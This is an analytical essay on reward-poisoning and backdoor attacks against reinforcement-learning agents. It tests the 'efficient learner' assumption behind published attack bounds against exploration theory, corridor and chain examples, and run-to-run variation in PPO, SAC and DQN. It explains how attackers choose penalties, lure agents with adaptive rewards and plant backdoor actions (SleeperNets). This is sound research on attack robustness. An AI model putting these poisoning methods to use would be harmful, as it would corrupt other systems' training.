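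2. The learned policy's poisoned return is V − ΔN. It is within ε of the best, which is at least V̂, so V − V̂ ≥ ΔN − ε.
3. Together these give ΔN − ε ≤ AN. If Δ is larger than A, then N ≤ ε/(Δ − A), and V − V̂ ≤ εA/(Δ − A).

With ε = 400, A = 10 and Δ = 25, the agent takes at most 27 penalised actions per episode on average, and its true return exceeds V̂ by at most 267. If V̂ is 100, the return from a successful run is at most 367, out of a possible 3,500. Including failed runs, the expected return is at most 398 for p = 0.01, compared with 134 under the stricter condition.

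The corridor example shows that the bound can't be improved in general. With a penalty of 3 for stepping right out of the leftmost cell, V̂ is −2 and A is 2.7, the difference in true return between walking to the exit and staying at the wall. Suppose the agent walks out in one episode in three. Its poisoned return is then −2.1, so its value gap is 0.1, and its true return is −1.1, which is 0.9 above V̂. The formula gives the same gain, 0.1 × 2.7/0.3 = 0.9. The narrow margin of 0.3 weakens the attack, because it lets the agent gain nine times its value gap. With a penalty of Δ = 10, the same value gap would allow a gain of only 0.04.

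Raising the penalty may not solve the attacker's problem, because ε may grow with it. Larger penalties make returns in the poisoned environment vary more, and a learner's shortfall may grow on the same scale. If ε stays at 16 times Δ, as in the example above, raising Δ from 25 to 250 reduces the possible excess from 267 to 167, and no further increase brings it below 160.

The derivation also needs the reference policy to be the best unpenalised one from every state the agent might reach, including states reachable only through a penalised action. In an episode with a time limit, that policy may have to take the remaining time into account. *e-COP* (2024) notes that a policy that ignores time can be far from optimal in such tasks. V̂ is then the return of the best unpenalised policy that can use the remaining time, which may be higher than the return of the best one that can't.

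### When one action decides the episode

The softer bound gives no information if A is at least as large as Δ. This can easily happen when one action decides the rest of an episode. In the earlier example of two corridors with rewards of 100 and 10, choosing the better corridor has an advantage of 90. A penalty of 25 leaves it worth 75, so an efficient agent still chooses it and the attack fails.

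An attack can also succeed when the bound gives no guarantee. Suppose the attacker penalises stepping right in all four cells of the original corridor, with Δ = 1. In the cell next to the exit, one penalised step can be worth 2.7, so A exceeds Δ. But an agent that starts at the wall incurs four penalties on the way out, so it does better to stay, for a return of −2, than to leave, for a return of −3.3.

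The size of A is hard to judge in the tasks researchers use. A is the gain from taking one penalised action and then returning to allowed ones, so it may be small in Hopper if the agent would soon fall over anyway. It may be larger in LunarLander, where a single engine burst just before touchdown might decide whether the agent lands or crashes, and Xu and colleagues' penalty there was only 4. They do not estimate A or anything equivalent, and a black-box attacker can't calculate it.

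### Continuous actions and the edge of the penalised region

The bound on corrupted steps changes when actions are continuous. An agent can be slightly away from the optimal action without entering the penalised region, so not every imprecise action costs the attacker anything. Let r₀ be the smallest distance, over all states, between the best allowed action and the penalised region. The attacker changes the reward only when the agent's action is at least r₀ away from the best one. If the average distance is at most δ, this can happen on at most δT/r₀ steps, so the bound becomes

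C ≤ (1 − p)(δ/r₀)T + pT.

With δ = 0.05 and r₀ = 0.25, successful runs need corruption on at most 20% of steps. With r₀ = 0.05, the bound rises to 100% of steps, which is no limit. At r₀ = 0, the bound is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

In practice, r₀ is likely to be zero. Suppose π† applies no force to a joint and action evasion penalises every force between −0.6 and 0.6. If the ideal force is 0.5, the best allowed force may well be 0.6, on the edge of the penalised region. One such state is enough to make r₀ zero, because r₀ is the minimum over all states. An agent that stays at the edge and explores with symmetrical noise would enter the penalised region on about half its steps, however small the noise. Under action inducing, the edge itself is also penalised, so there may be no best allowed action, only better and better ones approaching the edge.

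A large radius causes a different problem for action evasion. On this scale, the middle of a box-shaped action space is at most 0.5 from any other point. If π† chooses the middle action and r is above 0.5, the attacker penalises every action. No unpenalised policy exists, so V̂ is undefined and Theorem 5.5 doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues chose radii between 0.3 and 0.75, so some of their settings could have this problem wherever the random policy's action is close to the middle.

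The adaptive target attack avoids these difficulties because its penalty does not jump at a threshold. A small error brings only a small penalty, and C depends on δ without division by another distance.

### Failure to learn helps only one of the attackers

The term pV* in the untargeted bound covers the case where an agent fails to learn in the poisoned environment but ends with an excellent policy in the true one. This is the worst case for the attacker, but it is usually unlikely, because an agent that can't learn a task generally performs badly at it. If failed runs average a true return of 20 and successful ones 100, then with p = 0.3 the overall average is 76. The failures help the attacker by lowering the average return, even though they raise the theorem's bound from 134 to 1,120.

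A targeted attacker gets no such benefit, because an agent can perform badly in many ways, and only one of them is the target policy. An attacker who wants a vehicle to take a particular turning, for example, gains nothing from an agent that never learns to drive. An agent that chooses at random among three actions departs from the target policy on two thirds of its steps on average. If runs fail in this way with probability p = 0.3, and δ = 0.05 in successful runs, the average distance is about 0.24, nearly five times what it would be without failures.

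Some kinds of learner failure can still hurt an untargeted attacker. An agent that ignores the penalties may learn the true task well, and V* is then a realistic figure for the failed runs. An agent that fails by acting at random also uses up the attacker's budget quickly, although with three actions this takes twice as long under action evasion as under action inducing.

### Why an efficient learner is open to attack

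Regardless of the particular penalty rule, the proofs imply that an agent under attack can't distinguish the poisoned environment from an ordinary one in which R̂ is the true reward. If the agent learns efficiently in the ordinary environment, then under attack it learns what the attacker wants.

An agent could resist the attack only by also failing in the ordinary environment, where following R̂ is correct. A learner that is efficient in every environment is therefore vulnerable to such attacks. The same reasoning holds for imperfect learners, since an agent with a value gap of 400 in the ordinary environment has the same gap under attack. Researchers can therefore measure the relevant ε, δ and p by training the agent in an environment with R̂ as its ordinary reward, without simulating an attacker.

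Xu and colleagues explain the vulnerability differently. They say that an agent under attack may not sample the environment enough and may mistake a suboptimal policy for the best one. More sampling doesn't help during the attack, because a penalised action brings the false reward every time. It helps only after the attacker's budget has run out, when an agent that retries the penalised actions can discover their true rewards.

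*SleeperNets* (2024) uses the same logic for backdoor attacks, which aim to make the agent take a chosen action in certain poisoned states. Under the attack's false rewards, a policy's value in a poisoned state equals the probability that it takes the chosen action, so an optimal policy always takes that action there. The paper then argues that a training algorithm must produce such a policy because it is designed to maximise return. This assumes that the algorithm achieves what it was designed to do. In this case, however, the guarantee weakens only gradually as the agent falls further short of optimal. An agent whose value in a poisoned state is 0.1 below the maximum still takes the chosen action 90% of the time.

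The argument may not apply to a learner that knows something about which rewards are possible. In MountainCar every true reward is −1, so a learner that knows this could discard a reward of −3.5. It would then be inefficient in environments where −3.5 is a true reward, but that doesn't matter if it never has to learn in one. Such knowledge is harder to get when the rewards are clicks or people's ratings.

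Efficiency also protects an agent from some false rewards. Xu and colleagues analyse a simple attack that changes the reward by a fixed amount at random times, whatever the agent is doing. If every episode has 1,000 steps and the attacker subtracts 25 on 1% of them, every policy loses 250 per episode on average. The best policy stays the same, so an efficient learner still finds it. To mislead such a learner, an attacker has to change which policies are best, and how much corruption this takes depends on the environment. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that in some environments it takes a lot, even when the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defences.

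## Exploration theory: learners for which the assumption is provably false

False rewards can only teach an agent about states it reaches. In some environments, an agent that explores only through occasional random moves almost never gets far from its usual path, so the efficient-learner assumption can be false for any realistic length of training.

### Teaching the far end of the corridor

Zhang and colleagues prove their results for an agent that explores at a fixed rate and uses Q-learning, the method behind DQN, with a table instead of a neural network. The attacker tries to minimise the number of steps on which the agent's table still favours an unwanted action in at least one of a set of target states.

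For an attack with a fixed rule, they show that this cost is at most proportional to L⁵, where L is roughly the number of steps the agent needs to try every action in every state. L can grow exponentially with the number of states. The evidence that fixed attacks are slow comes from the corridor, since an upper limit can't prove it.

In their version, the agent starts in the cell next to the exit. The target policy π† is to go right everywhere except in the leftmost cell, where the agent should walk into the wall. Once the agent has learned to go right, it exits immediately, so it can reach the leftmost cell only through a run of random moves to the left. At an exploration rate of 10%, it moves left on 5% of its steps. The first move left takes 20 steps on average. Each further cell takes 20 steps plus 19 times as long as the previous one, because the agent usually falls back and has to start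 again.

| Cells before the exit | Average steps until the agent first reaches the leftmost cell |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 420 |
| 4 | 8,040 |
| 5 | 152,840 |
| 10 | about 380 billion |

These figures come from the recursion in Zhang and colleagues' appendix. The closed formula printed below it must contain an error, since it gives about 1.2 steps for two cells.

In their simulation of the corridor with four cells before the exit, a fixed attack with a per-step budget of B = 0.2 had an average cost of 9,430 steps. The agent needs 8,040 steps just to reach the leftmost cell, so most of the cost was probably waiting for it to get there.

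An adaptive attacker can avoid the wait by reading the agent's table. It first makes going left attractive, which lures the agent to the farthest target state. After teaching the wanted action there, it moves on to nearer states without undoing what it has taught. With B = 1, this took 30.4 steps on average. The larger budget explains only part of the difference, because the best fixed attacks found improved only slightly as B increased. At B = 0.1, however, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. In corridors of 3 to 12 states with B = 2, the number of steps grew roughly exponentially with length for the best fixed attack and linearly for the adaptive attack.

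The proof that adaptive attacks are fast requires a budget large enough never to restrict the attacker, and few target states. The bound contains the factor (A/q)ᵏ, where A is the number of actions, q the exploration rate and k the number of target states. With two actions and an exploration rate of 10%, this factor is 400 for two target states and 3.2 million for five. The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if k grows no faster than the logarithm of that number.

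*The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2020) shows that even an adaptive teacher, who reads the agent's table and can give any reward, needs a number of steps that is exponential in the distance to the most remote state in the worst case. The paper's example has a long row of states in which any exploratory move sends the agent to a dead end for the rest of the episode. If 10% of moves are exploratory, the agent gets through a row of 100 states about once in 38,000 episodes, even if it already prefers the right action in every state and the teacher can choose among the possible next states.

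All of this is consistent with the efficient-learner assumption. In the corridor, an agent that has learned to go right has a value gap of zero and makes a wrong move on only 5% of its steps, so it satisfies both clauses even if it never visits the leftmost cell. Xu and Singh would count the attack as a success, because they average the action distance over the steps the agent takes. Zhang and colleagues would count it as a failure until the agent has also learned what to do at the wall. The difference matters to an attacker who cares about how the agent acts in rare situations, such as a driving emergency, because the action clause guarantees almost nothing there.

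### A chain that random exploration can't cross

The assumption does fail if the only reward is at the far end of a chain of states. Suppose the chain has n states, each with one action that advances the agent and one that ends the attempt. The agent receives a reward of 1 for getting through the last state. Until it has done so once, its rewards give no basis for preferring either action. If it chooses uniformly at random, each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

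A random attempt lasts about two steps on average, and the agent needs about 3 × 2ⁿ attempts for a 95% chance of finding the reward. The action clause requires even longer training, because half the steps during the search are wrong. Even if the agent makes no mistakes after the search, the action gap δ falls to 0.05 only when the search takes up at most a tenth of training.

| States in the chain | Chance of success per attempt | Steps for a 95% chance of finding the reward | Length of training T needed for δ = 0.05 |
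|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 6,100 | 61,000 |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 6.4 billion | 64 billion |

The 600,000 steps Xu and Singh used for HalfCheetah would be plenty for the chain of ten, but the chain of 30 needs about 100,000 times as many. These figures are optimistic, because a small reward for ending the attempt can make the wrong action look best. An agent with an exploration rate of 10% then advances only 5% of the time, and its chance of crossing even ten states is about 1 in 10 trillion.

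The lock with 20 switches is hard for every algorithm, but the chain of 30 has only 30 states, and an agent that tracks which actions it has not yet tried can work through them. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, give a bound for one such algorithm, R-MAX, in deterministic environments. The bound is the number of states times the number of actions times the episode length, or about 1,800 steps here. So the assumption can be true of one learner and false of another in the same environment.

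Strategic exploration also has hard cases, but they are milder. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) uses an environment where a single wrong action puts the reward out of reach to prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of S²AH³/ε² data, for S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a value gap of ε. This bound grows much more slowly with H than 2ᴴ.

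### When simple exploration is enough

Random exploration often works in practice. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which it provably works. They scale rewards so that no episode's total exceeds 1. An agent that currently favours a poor policy will find a better one sooner if the improvement is large, and if its random moves often take it where the better policy would go.

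They combine these two factors in the myopic exploration gap, α. In a finite environment, α is roughly the improvement in return divided by √c, where c is the ratio of how often the better policy visits some state and action to how often the exploring agent does. For each poor policy, α is calculated with the alternative policy that makes it largest. The number of episodes in which the agent still favours poor policies is at most roughly proportional to 1/α². They also construct environments in which this number must be nearly that large.

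A grid where the agent needs 13 moves to reach a goal shows how much this depends on the rewards. The agent has four actions and an exploration rate of 10%.

- If only the goal brings a reward, 1/α² is about 2.7 × 10²¹.
- If there is also a small reward every two steps along the way, 1/α² is at most about 1.1 million.
- If the small rewards lead to a different corner, the agent follows them and gets stuck. For a policy that collects them all, 1/α² is again about 2.7 × 10²¹.

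The guarantee requires the agent to fit its estimates exactly, using a set of functions that can represent every value the calculation needs. Nobody can normally verify this for a neural network.

Dann and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, an agent that acts at random on a suitable share of steps is a no-regret learner even in the worst case. The guarantee is extremely weak because the bound on average regret shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/(H+2)), where N is the number of episodes. Halving the bound takes 2^(H+2) times as many episodes, or 4,096 times as many when H = 10 and 4.3 billion when H = 30. An attack that works against every no-regret learner may therefore take impractically long to work against this one.

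Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a measure that predicts when PPO and DQN succeed. They start from a simple algorithm that chooses the actions of an episode one at a time. To choose each action, it tries every sequence of the next k actions m times, playing randomly from there to the end of the episode. It then keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average return. This takes H²Aᵏm steps. The effective horizon is k + log_A(m), using the k and m that require the fewest steps while giving the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If the effective horizon is much shorter than the episode, random exploration should be enough.

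BRIDGE is a collection of 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, Procgen and MiniGrid, with every state and transition computed. In 104 of them, an agent can play optimally by always choosing the action with the highest average return if every later action is random. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

In the environments an algorithm solved, the number of steps it took had a rank correlation with the effective-horizon bound of 0.81 for PPO and 0.74 for DQN, compared with 0.24 and 0.15 for the worst-case bound. The two algorithms' step counts correlated with each other at 0.77, so the effective-horizon bound predicts each algorithm's step count about as well as the other algorithm's step count does. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2 and the worst-case bound is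 about 10²⁵ steps. PPO and DQN each solved it in under 1.5 million steps.

The result also holds when the environment is partly random. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. Their version of the algorithm, which explores purely at random and learns with a neural network, succeeded in 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and in none where both failed.

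This is good evidence that deep agents can be efficient in many standard tasks despite their crude exploration. It also suggests that they fail when the effective horizon is long, although a correlation can't establish this for any particular task.

### Do immediate penalties make learning easy?

The attacker needs the agent to learn efficiently in the poisoned environment, which may be easier than the original. Xu and Singh argue that it is, because their penalties are immediate and consistently favour the target action. The 30-state chain, which takes billions of steps to search without the attack, is the best case for this argument. If π† is to advance in every state, the agent is penalised as soon as it takes a wrong action. A table-based agent whose estimates all start at zero then needs only about one penalty per state to learn the way through, apart from the errors that exploration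 causes.

The effective horizon makes the argument more precise. Suppose there are A discrete actions and every episode has the same length. If the agent acts at random from the next step on, its expected later penalties don't depend on its current action, so the attack lowers the value of each non-target action by exactly Δ relative to the target action. If Δ is larger than any advantage a non-target action has in true return under random play, the target action looks best in every state. If π† is also optimal in the poisoned environment, as the targeted theorem requires, looking one action ahead is enough (k = 1).

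Even so, learning may be slow. In an episode of 200 steps with three actions, the total penalty for later random moves has a standard deviation of about 6.7Δ. An algorithm that compares whole returns would need several hundred episodes per action to detect a difference of Δ reliably. One that learns from each immediate reward could need far fewer, but the number can't be derived from this argument.

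The immediacy of rewards may matter less than Xu and Singh suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues compare an environment that rewards each correct action immediately with one that gives the same total reward at the end of the episode. The effective horizon is short in both because a partly correct sequence of actions still receives partial reward, but it is long when only a completely correct sequence is rewarded.

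The calculation fails when an action can end the episode early. In CartPole, which has two actions, random play incurs an average penalty of Δ/2 per step. If a non-target action makes the pole fall three steps sooner, it incurs a penalty of Δ now but avoids 1.5Δ later. When Δ is large compared with the true reward of 1 per step, the non-target action looks better to an agent that plays randomly afterwards. Raising Δ further doesn't help, since both penalties grow with it. The problem should fade once the agent has learned the target actions in later states, because surviving then incurs no penalty, but it could slow learning at the start.

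The agent also can't learn from penalties in states it doesn't visit. At the far end of the ten-cell corridor, a penalty would arrive immediately, but the agent would take about 380 billion steps to get there. The adaptive attack solves this problem by luring the agent.

Sometimes the agent's poor exploration helps the attacker. Suppose the reward at the end of the 30-state chain is 100, π† ends each attempt at once, and Δ = 3. Crossing the chain incurs 90 in penalties, for a net return of 10, while π† returns 0. So π† isn't optimal in the poisoned environment, and the theorem gives no guarantee. But an agent that has learned to avoid the penalties and explores at a rate of 10% has about a 1 in 10³⁹ chance of crossing per attempt. It will follow π† for the whole of training, so the attack succeeds.

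The argument is weaker for action evasion. An agent can quickly learn to avoid the penalised actions, but it can't learn from the penalties which of the remaining actions are good. Finding the best unpenalised policy may be as hard as the original task.

It is less certain how well these theories predict the effect of changed rewards on deep agents. Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with extra rewards meant to help the agent without changing the optimal policy. The predicted and actual changes in learning time had a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, well below the correlations for the original environments. Their analysis also excludes tasks with continuous actions, such as HalfCheetah. For discrete tasks, researchers could use BRIDGE to test the predictions directly by recomputing the effective horizon with the poisoned rewards and then training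 PPO and DQN on them.

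## Measurements of deep agents trained without an attack

The effective horizon helps predict which tasks PPO and DQN can learn, but the attack bounds need values for ε, δ and p, which researchers rarely publish. They mostly publish returns, which give a fair amount of information about ε, less about p and very little about δ.

### Baselines from the poisoning experiments

Xu and colleagues' unattacked agents fell short of the listed maximum by 20% to 22% in HalfCheetah and by about 12% in Hopper. For these figures, the researchers tested the policy after every epoch and averaged the highest score from each of ten runs. Test scores vary partly by chance, so the highest of many tends to overstate the agent's performance and understate ε.

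The maximum returns are also uncertain. For MountainCar, Xu and colleagues set the maximum to the return of the best policy their most efficient algorithm learned, so that algorithm's value gap is about zero by construction. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) lists the highest returns observed in much larger experiments, and these returns differ considerably from Xu and colleagues' maxima.

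| Task | Maximum listed in the poisoning paper | Highest return observed in the larger experiments |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12,000 | 8,718 |
| Hopper | 4,000 | 3,749 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged body that walks) | 5,000 | 6,704 |
| Swimmer | 120 | 347 |

The two groups may have used different versions of the tasks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But a Swimmer agent with a return of 120 has a value gap of zero by the first column and 227 by the second. In Hopper, a return of 3,500 is about 12% short of one maximum and 7% short of the other. In HalfCheetah, Xu and colleagues' DDPG and TD3 agents had returns above the highest in the second column.

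An average over ten runs also can't separate the value gap ε from the failure probability p. Ten runs at 3,500 have the same average as nine at 3,850 and one at 350. If the best possible return is 4,000, the first set fits ε = 500 with no failures, and the second fits ε = 150 with p = 0.1. The smaller the ε required, the more runs count as failures. A useful measurement therefore has to show the distribution of individual runs, but Xu and colleagues' table of variation between runs covers only attacked agents.

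### The same algorithm in different code

Xu and colleagues also ran PPO on Swimmer in the code of an earlier poisoning paper. Without an attack, the agent averaged a reward of 30 per episode, a quarter of their listed maximum. They say PPO learns less well in this code than in their own and attribute this to the implementation. Part of the difference may come from how they measured performance, since the 30 is an average over all 600 training episodes, including the early ones, while their main results use the best policy from each run.

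Implementation can matter. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) catalogues programming errors, including leaving out exploration altogether and badly setting the exploration rate or the speed at which it falls. Some developers relied on DQN's network to vary its actions enough without deliberate exploration.

Smaller design choices also matter. Tanaka and Mahmood added two kinds of normalisation, which keep the signals inside a neural network at a standard size. PPO's runs became more alike or its returns improved, while SAC's runs generally varied as much as before or more. The values of ε, δ and p therefore depend on the specific program and its settings, so an attacker who knew only that the agent was using PPO wouldn't know them.

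### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed determines the random numbers a program draws, such as those used for the network's initial weights and for exploration. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a drone-hovering task with the same seed produced identical policies. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.1 and a standard deviation of 1.3, or 7% of the average. Variation that small would hardly affect the attack bounds, but returns on other tasks vary far more between seeds.

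*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that Henderson and colleagues (2018) changed only the random seed in several MuJoCo tasks and got learning curves that did not overlap. It also reports that Agarwal and colleagues (2021) re-examined published improvements on Atari games and found that several vanished or reversed once they accounted for statistical uncertainty.

Tanaka and Mahmood provide the best evidence on p, because they ran each algorithm 100 times per task. They trained PPO for 10 million steps and SAC for 1 million on 59 continuous-control tasks, 48 of them from the DeepMind Control Suite, and scored each run by its average return over all of training. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed, scoring near zero. With 100 runs, the sampling error on this figure is about ±10 percentage points. A failure probability of 0.3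 was the worst case in the earlier table of attack bounds, where it raised the limit on a targeted agent's average distance from π† to 0.35.

The usual practice of reporting a mean and standard deviation can hide such failures. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score zero. The mean is 560 and the standard deviation is 367, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 193 to 927 and contains none of the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same problem with the pendulum. Only about a third of the score distributions for PPO and SAC were statistically compatible with a bell curve.

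Deep agents usually fail at some tasks. In 26 of the 48 Control Suite tasks, the 95th percentile of PPO's scores was below 200 out of 1,000, so about 95% of runs scored below 200. Some of these tasks may not allow high scores. But TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it, fell below 200 in only 17 tasks, with a twentieth of the training. So in at least nine tasks, PPO nearly always scored below 200 even though a better policy could be learned.

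A run can also look normal during training and then perform poorly in tests. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents trained with identical settings to reach goals in an 8×8 environment had test success rates ranging from about 26% to 67%. One agent reached 46% of its goals in training and 53% in tests, while another went from 39% to 67%.

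Results sometimes vary little between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve language models at programming, and the success rate of its 32-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about half a percentage point over three seeds. These models start with a great deal of knowledge, unlike the agents in the poisoning experiments, which start from nothing. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), an estimated effect of training on behaviour changed sign across three runs with the same objective.

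### How many runs it takes to see a failure

If 30% of runs fail, three runs all succeed about a third of the time, and ten runs all succeed about 3% of the time. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure probability as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 3% takes 100 successful runs. The ten runs in Xu and colleagues' experiments could therefore detect a very unreliable learner, but couldn't show that p is small enough to ignore.

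*CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, used 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the 95% confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 differed from them.

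### Estimates of the value gap

Each percentile of return gives a pair of values for ε and p. If the return at the 5th percentile is 300 below the best possible return, about 95% of runs come within 300 of the best, so ε = 300 goes with p = 0.05. The next table applies this to Tanaka and Mahmood's results for the last 100,000 steps of training, averaged over the 48 Control Suite tasks. TD-MPC2 is a later version of TD-MPC.

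| Algorithm | Training steps | Return at the 5th percentile | Median return | ε for p = 0.05 | ε for p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10 million | 21% | 30% | 33–79% | 24–70% |
| SAC | 1 million | 26% | 32% | 28–74% | 22–68% |
| TD-MPC | 500,000 | 42% | 49% | 12–58% | 5–51% |
| TD-MPC2 | 500,000 | 39% | 50% | 15–61% | 4–50% |

All figures are percentages of the maximum of 1,000. The values of ε are calculated from the published percentiles and given as ranges because nobody knows the best possible return in each task. The upper end is the value if that return is 1,000, which is too pessimistic for a task such as swinging up a pendulum, where the agent can't collect the full reward until the pendulum is upright. The lower end is the value if the best possible return is what TD-MPC2 achieved at its 95th percentile, 54% on average.

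These returns come from training, when the agents still explore. The value clause concerns the best policy an agent learns, so the relevant ε may be smaller. But a typical PPO agent's return fell short of another algorithm's by at least 24% of the maximum, which is hard to reconcile with a value gap much less than 1, where 1 is the whole range. SAC did little better. Xu and colleagues assume that both PPO and SAC are efficient, although their experiments used different tasks.

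The results for DQN are similar. Tanaka and Mahmood ran it 100 times on each of five Atari games, for 50 million steps, and compared it with Rainbow, which combines DQN with several refinements. They scaled returns so that the lowest they observed was 0% and the highest was 100%. In the last 500,000 steps, DQN's 95th percentile averaged 32%, while Rainbow's 5th percentile averaged 61%. Choosing a generous p doesn't help, because even the best DQN runs were far below what was possible. The DQN variants in Xu and colleagues' experiments are more advanced than plain DQN, so they may fall short by less.

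Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the best possible return exactly in BRIDGE, so their results avoid the uncertainty about it. In the 95 environments where PPO found an optimal policy, ε is zero, but p may be large. They define an algorithm's learning time by a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy and estimate it by the median over several runs, so an environment can count as solved even when up to half the runs fail. A failure in the other 60 environments does not imply a large value gap, because a policy just short of optimal also counts as a failure.

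### Why agents stay below the best

Some of the shortfall may come from poor exploration, and some from the network's failure to learn from what the agent has seen. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes to separate the two by comparing the learned policy with the best experience the agent collected. In a deterministic environment, an agent that once achieved a return of 900 can get it again by repeating the same actions. If its policy averages 500, its value gap is at least 400, whatever the best possible return is. If outcomes are random, the 900 may have been partly luck, so the gap could be smaller.

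Part of the gap for SAC may come from its objective, which also rewards acting randomly. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) note in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that such methods have struggled with control problems where performance is critical.

Another cause is loss of plasticity, in which networks become worse at learning as training goes on. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) described agents that overfit to their earliest experience and then learned poorly from later data. Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed that networks trained on a long series of tasks can gradually lose the ability to learn new ones. *AltNet* (2025) says that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, which makes it hard to tell directly whether a network has lost plasticity.

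According to *AltNet*, most remedies constrain or perturb the network's weights, or periodically reset part or all of the network. Penalizing large weights can slow their growth but sometimes makes the network's internal representations less varied, which is another symptom of the problem. A reset restores the ability to learn but discards what the network had learned, so the agent has to relearn it from stored experience.

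*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that agents lose the most plasticity very early in training, and lose more when their observations are noisy. With periodic resets, the drop in plasticity after each reset shrank until the network lost almost none between resets. When layer normalisation was combined with resets, a drop persisted after every reset. These experiments used four network updates per step to make any effect easier to see, so the losses may be smaller at ordinary settings.

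The same study distinguishes loss of plasticity from unstable value learning. An agent such as DQN or SAC trains its network towards targets that depend on the network's own estimates, so errors can compound. When this happened, performance collapsed, and noise made such collapses more likely. Loss of plasticity and overfitting to early data caused only gradual declines. In the efficient-learner assumption, a gradual decline increases ε and a collapse increases p.

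Returns can also fall late in training. In Tanaka and Mahmood's Atari experiments, DQN's median was 23% over all of training but 21% over the last 500,000 steps. Such a decline doesn't violate the value clause, which counts the best policy learned at any time, but it matters to someone who deploys the final policy.

An attacker might benefit from lost plasticity, because a network that has become bad at learning may keep the poisoned policy after the attacker's budget runs out. Training on one fixed reward function can't show how often this would happen.

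### The missing measurements of the action gap

There is much less evidence on δ. None of the studies above reports how far an unattacked deep agent's actions were from the optimal ones during training. Xu and colleagues and Xu and Singh found that agents came to avoid the penalised actions, but those agents were under attack. In most continuous tasks, δ can't be measured directly because nobody knows the optimal action. Theory doesn't provide a value either, because deep agents rely on heuristics to explore, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes.

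Researchers measure related quantities. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes cumulative regret from simple regret. Cumulative regret applies when an agent's rewards count while it learns, and simple regret applies when the agent trains first and is then judged on its final policy. Simple regret is close to the value gap. Cumulative regret covers the same period as the action gap but measures lost reward rather than wrong actions.

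Converting lost reward into a number of wrong actions requires knowing how much each wrong action reduces the reward. Suppose an agent with a few discrete actions averages 250 less reward per episode than the optimal policy, over episodes of 1,000 steps. If a wrong action never loses more than 10, the agent takes at least 25 wrong actions per episode on average, so δ is at least 0.025. If one wrong action can lose 250, the agent may take only one per episode, and δ could be 0.001. Neither case gives the upper limit on δ that the attack bounds need, because some wrong actions may lose almost no reward.

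Comparing returns early and late in training doesn't solve this. In Tanaka and Mahmood's Control Suite results, PPO's median return averaged 29% over all of training and 30% at the end, while SAC's averaged 26% and 32%. An agent that learned almost immediately would show a small difference, and so would one that never learned anything. PPO failed to learn many of the tasks, which probably explains much of its small difference.

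The exploration rate is no substitute either. Tanaka and Mahmood's DQN ended with a rate of 1% and had 18 actions to choose from, so random moves alone would make δ about 0.009 late in training. But its median return was 51 percentage points below Rainbow's, a gap that so few random moves are unlikely to explain. Most of the lost reward probably came from actions the agent chose because they had the highest estimated value.

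Test scores can hide the action gap completely. Jang, Yang and Choi (2025) point out in *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds* that researchers typically train agents with random exploration and evaluate them without it. Suppose a SAC-like agent has two actions with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and the weight on its randomness bonus is 0.1. The policy that maximises reward plus bonus takes the worse action 27% of the time. In training, the agent has an action gap of 0.27 and loses only 0.027 in reward per step. If it always took its preferred action in testing, it would get a perfect score.

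For discrete tasks, researchers could use BRIDGE to calculate all the optimal actions, including ties, and directly measure how often PPO or DQN takes one of them during training.

### From clean training to the poisoned environment

Even exact values from clean training wouldn't show whether an attack's guarantee applies, because learning may be easier or harder in the poisoned environment. For example, PPO might fail on the pendulum in far fewer than 30% of runs if every wrong action drew an immediate penalty.

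Large penalties could instead widen the value gap. The penalty in Xu and colleagues' HalfCheetah experiments was 42 per step. Without a limit on each episode, an agent penalised on all 1,000 steps would lose 42,000, which would widen the range of returns from 12,000 to 54,000. If the agent's value gap stayed at 20% of the range, it would grow from 2,400 to 10,800. Nobody has shown that the gap grows in proportion to the range, but a clean baseline can't rule it out.

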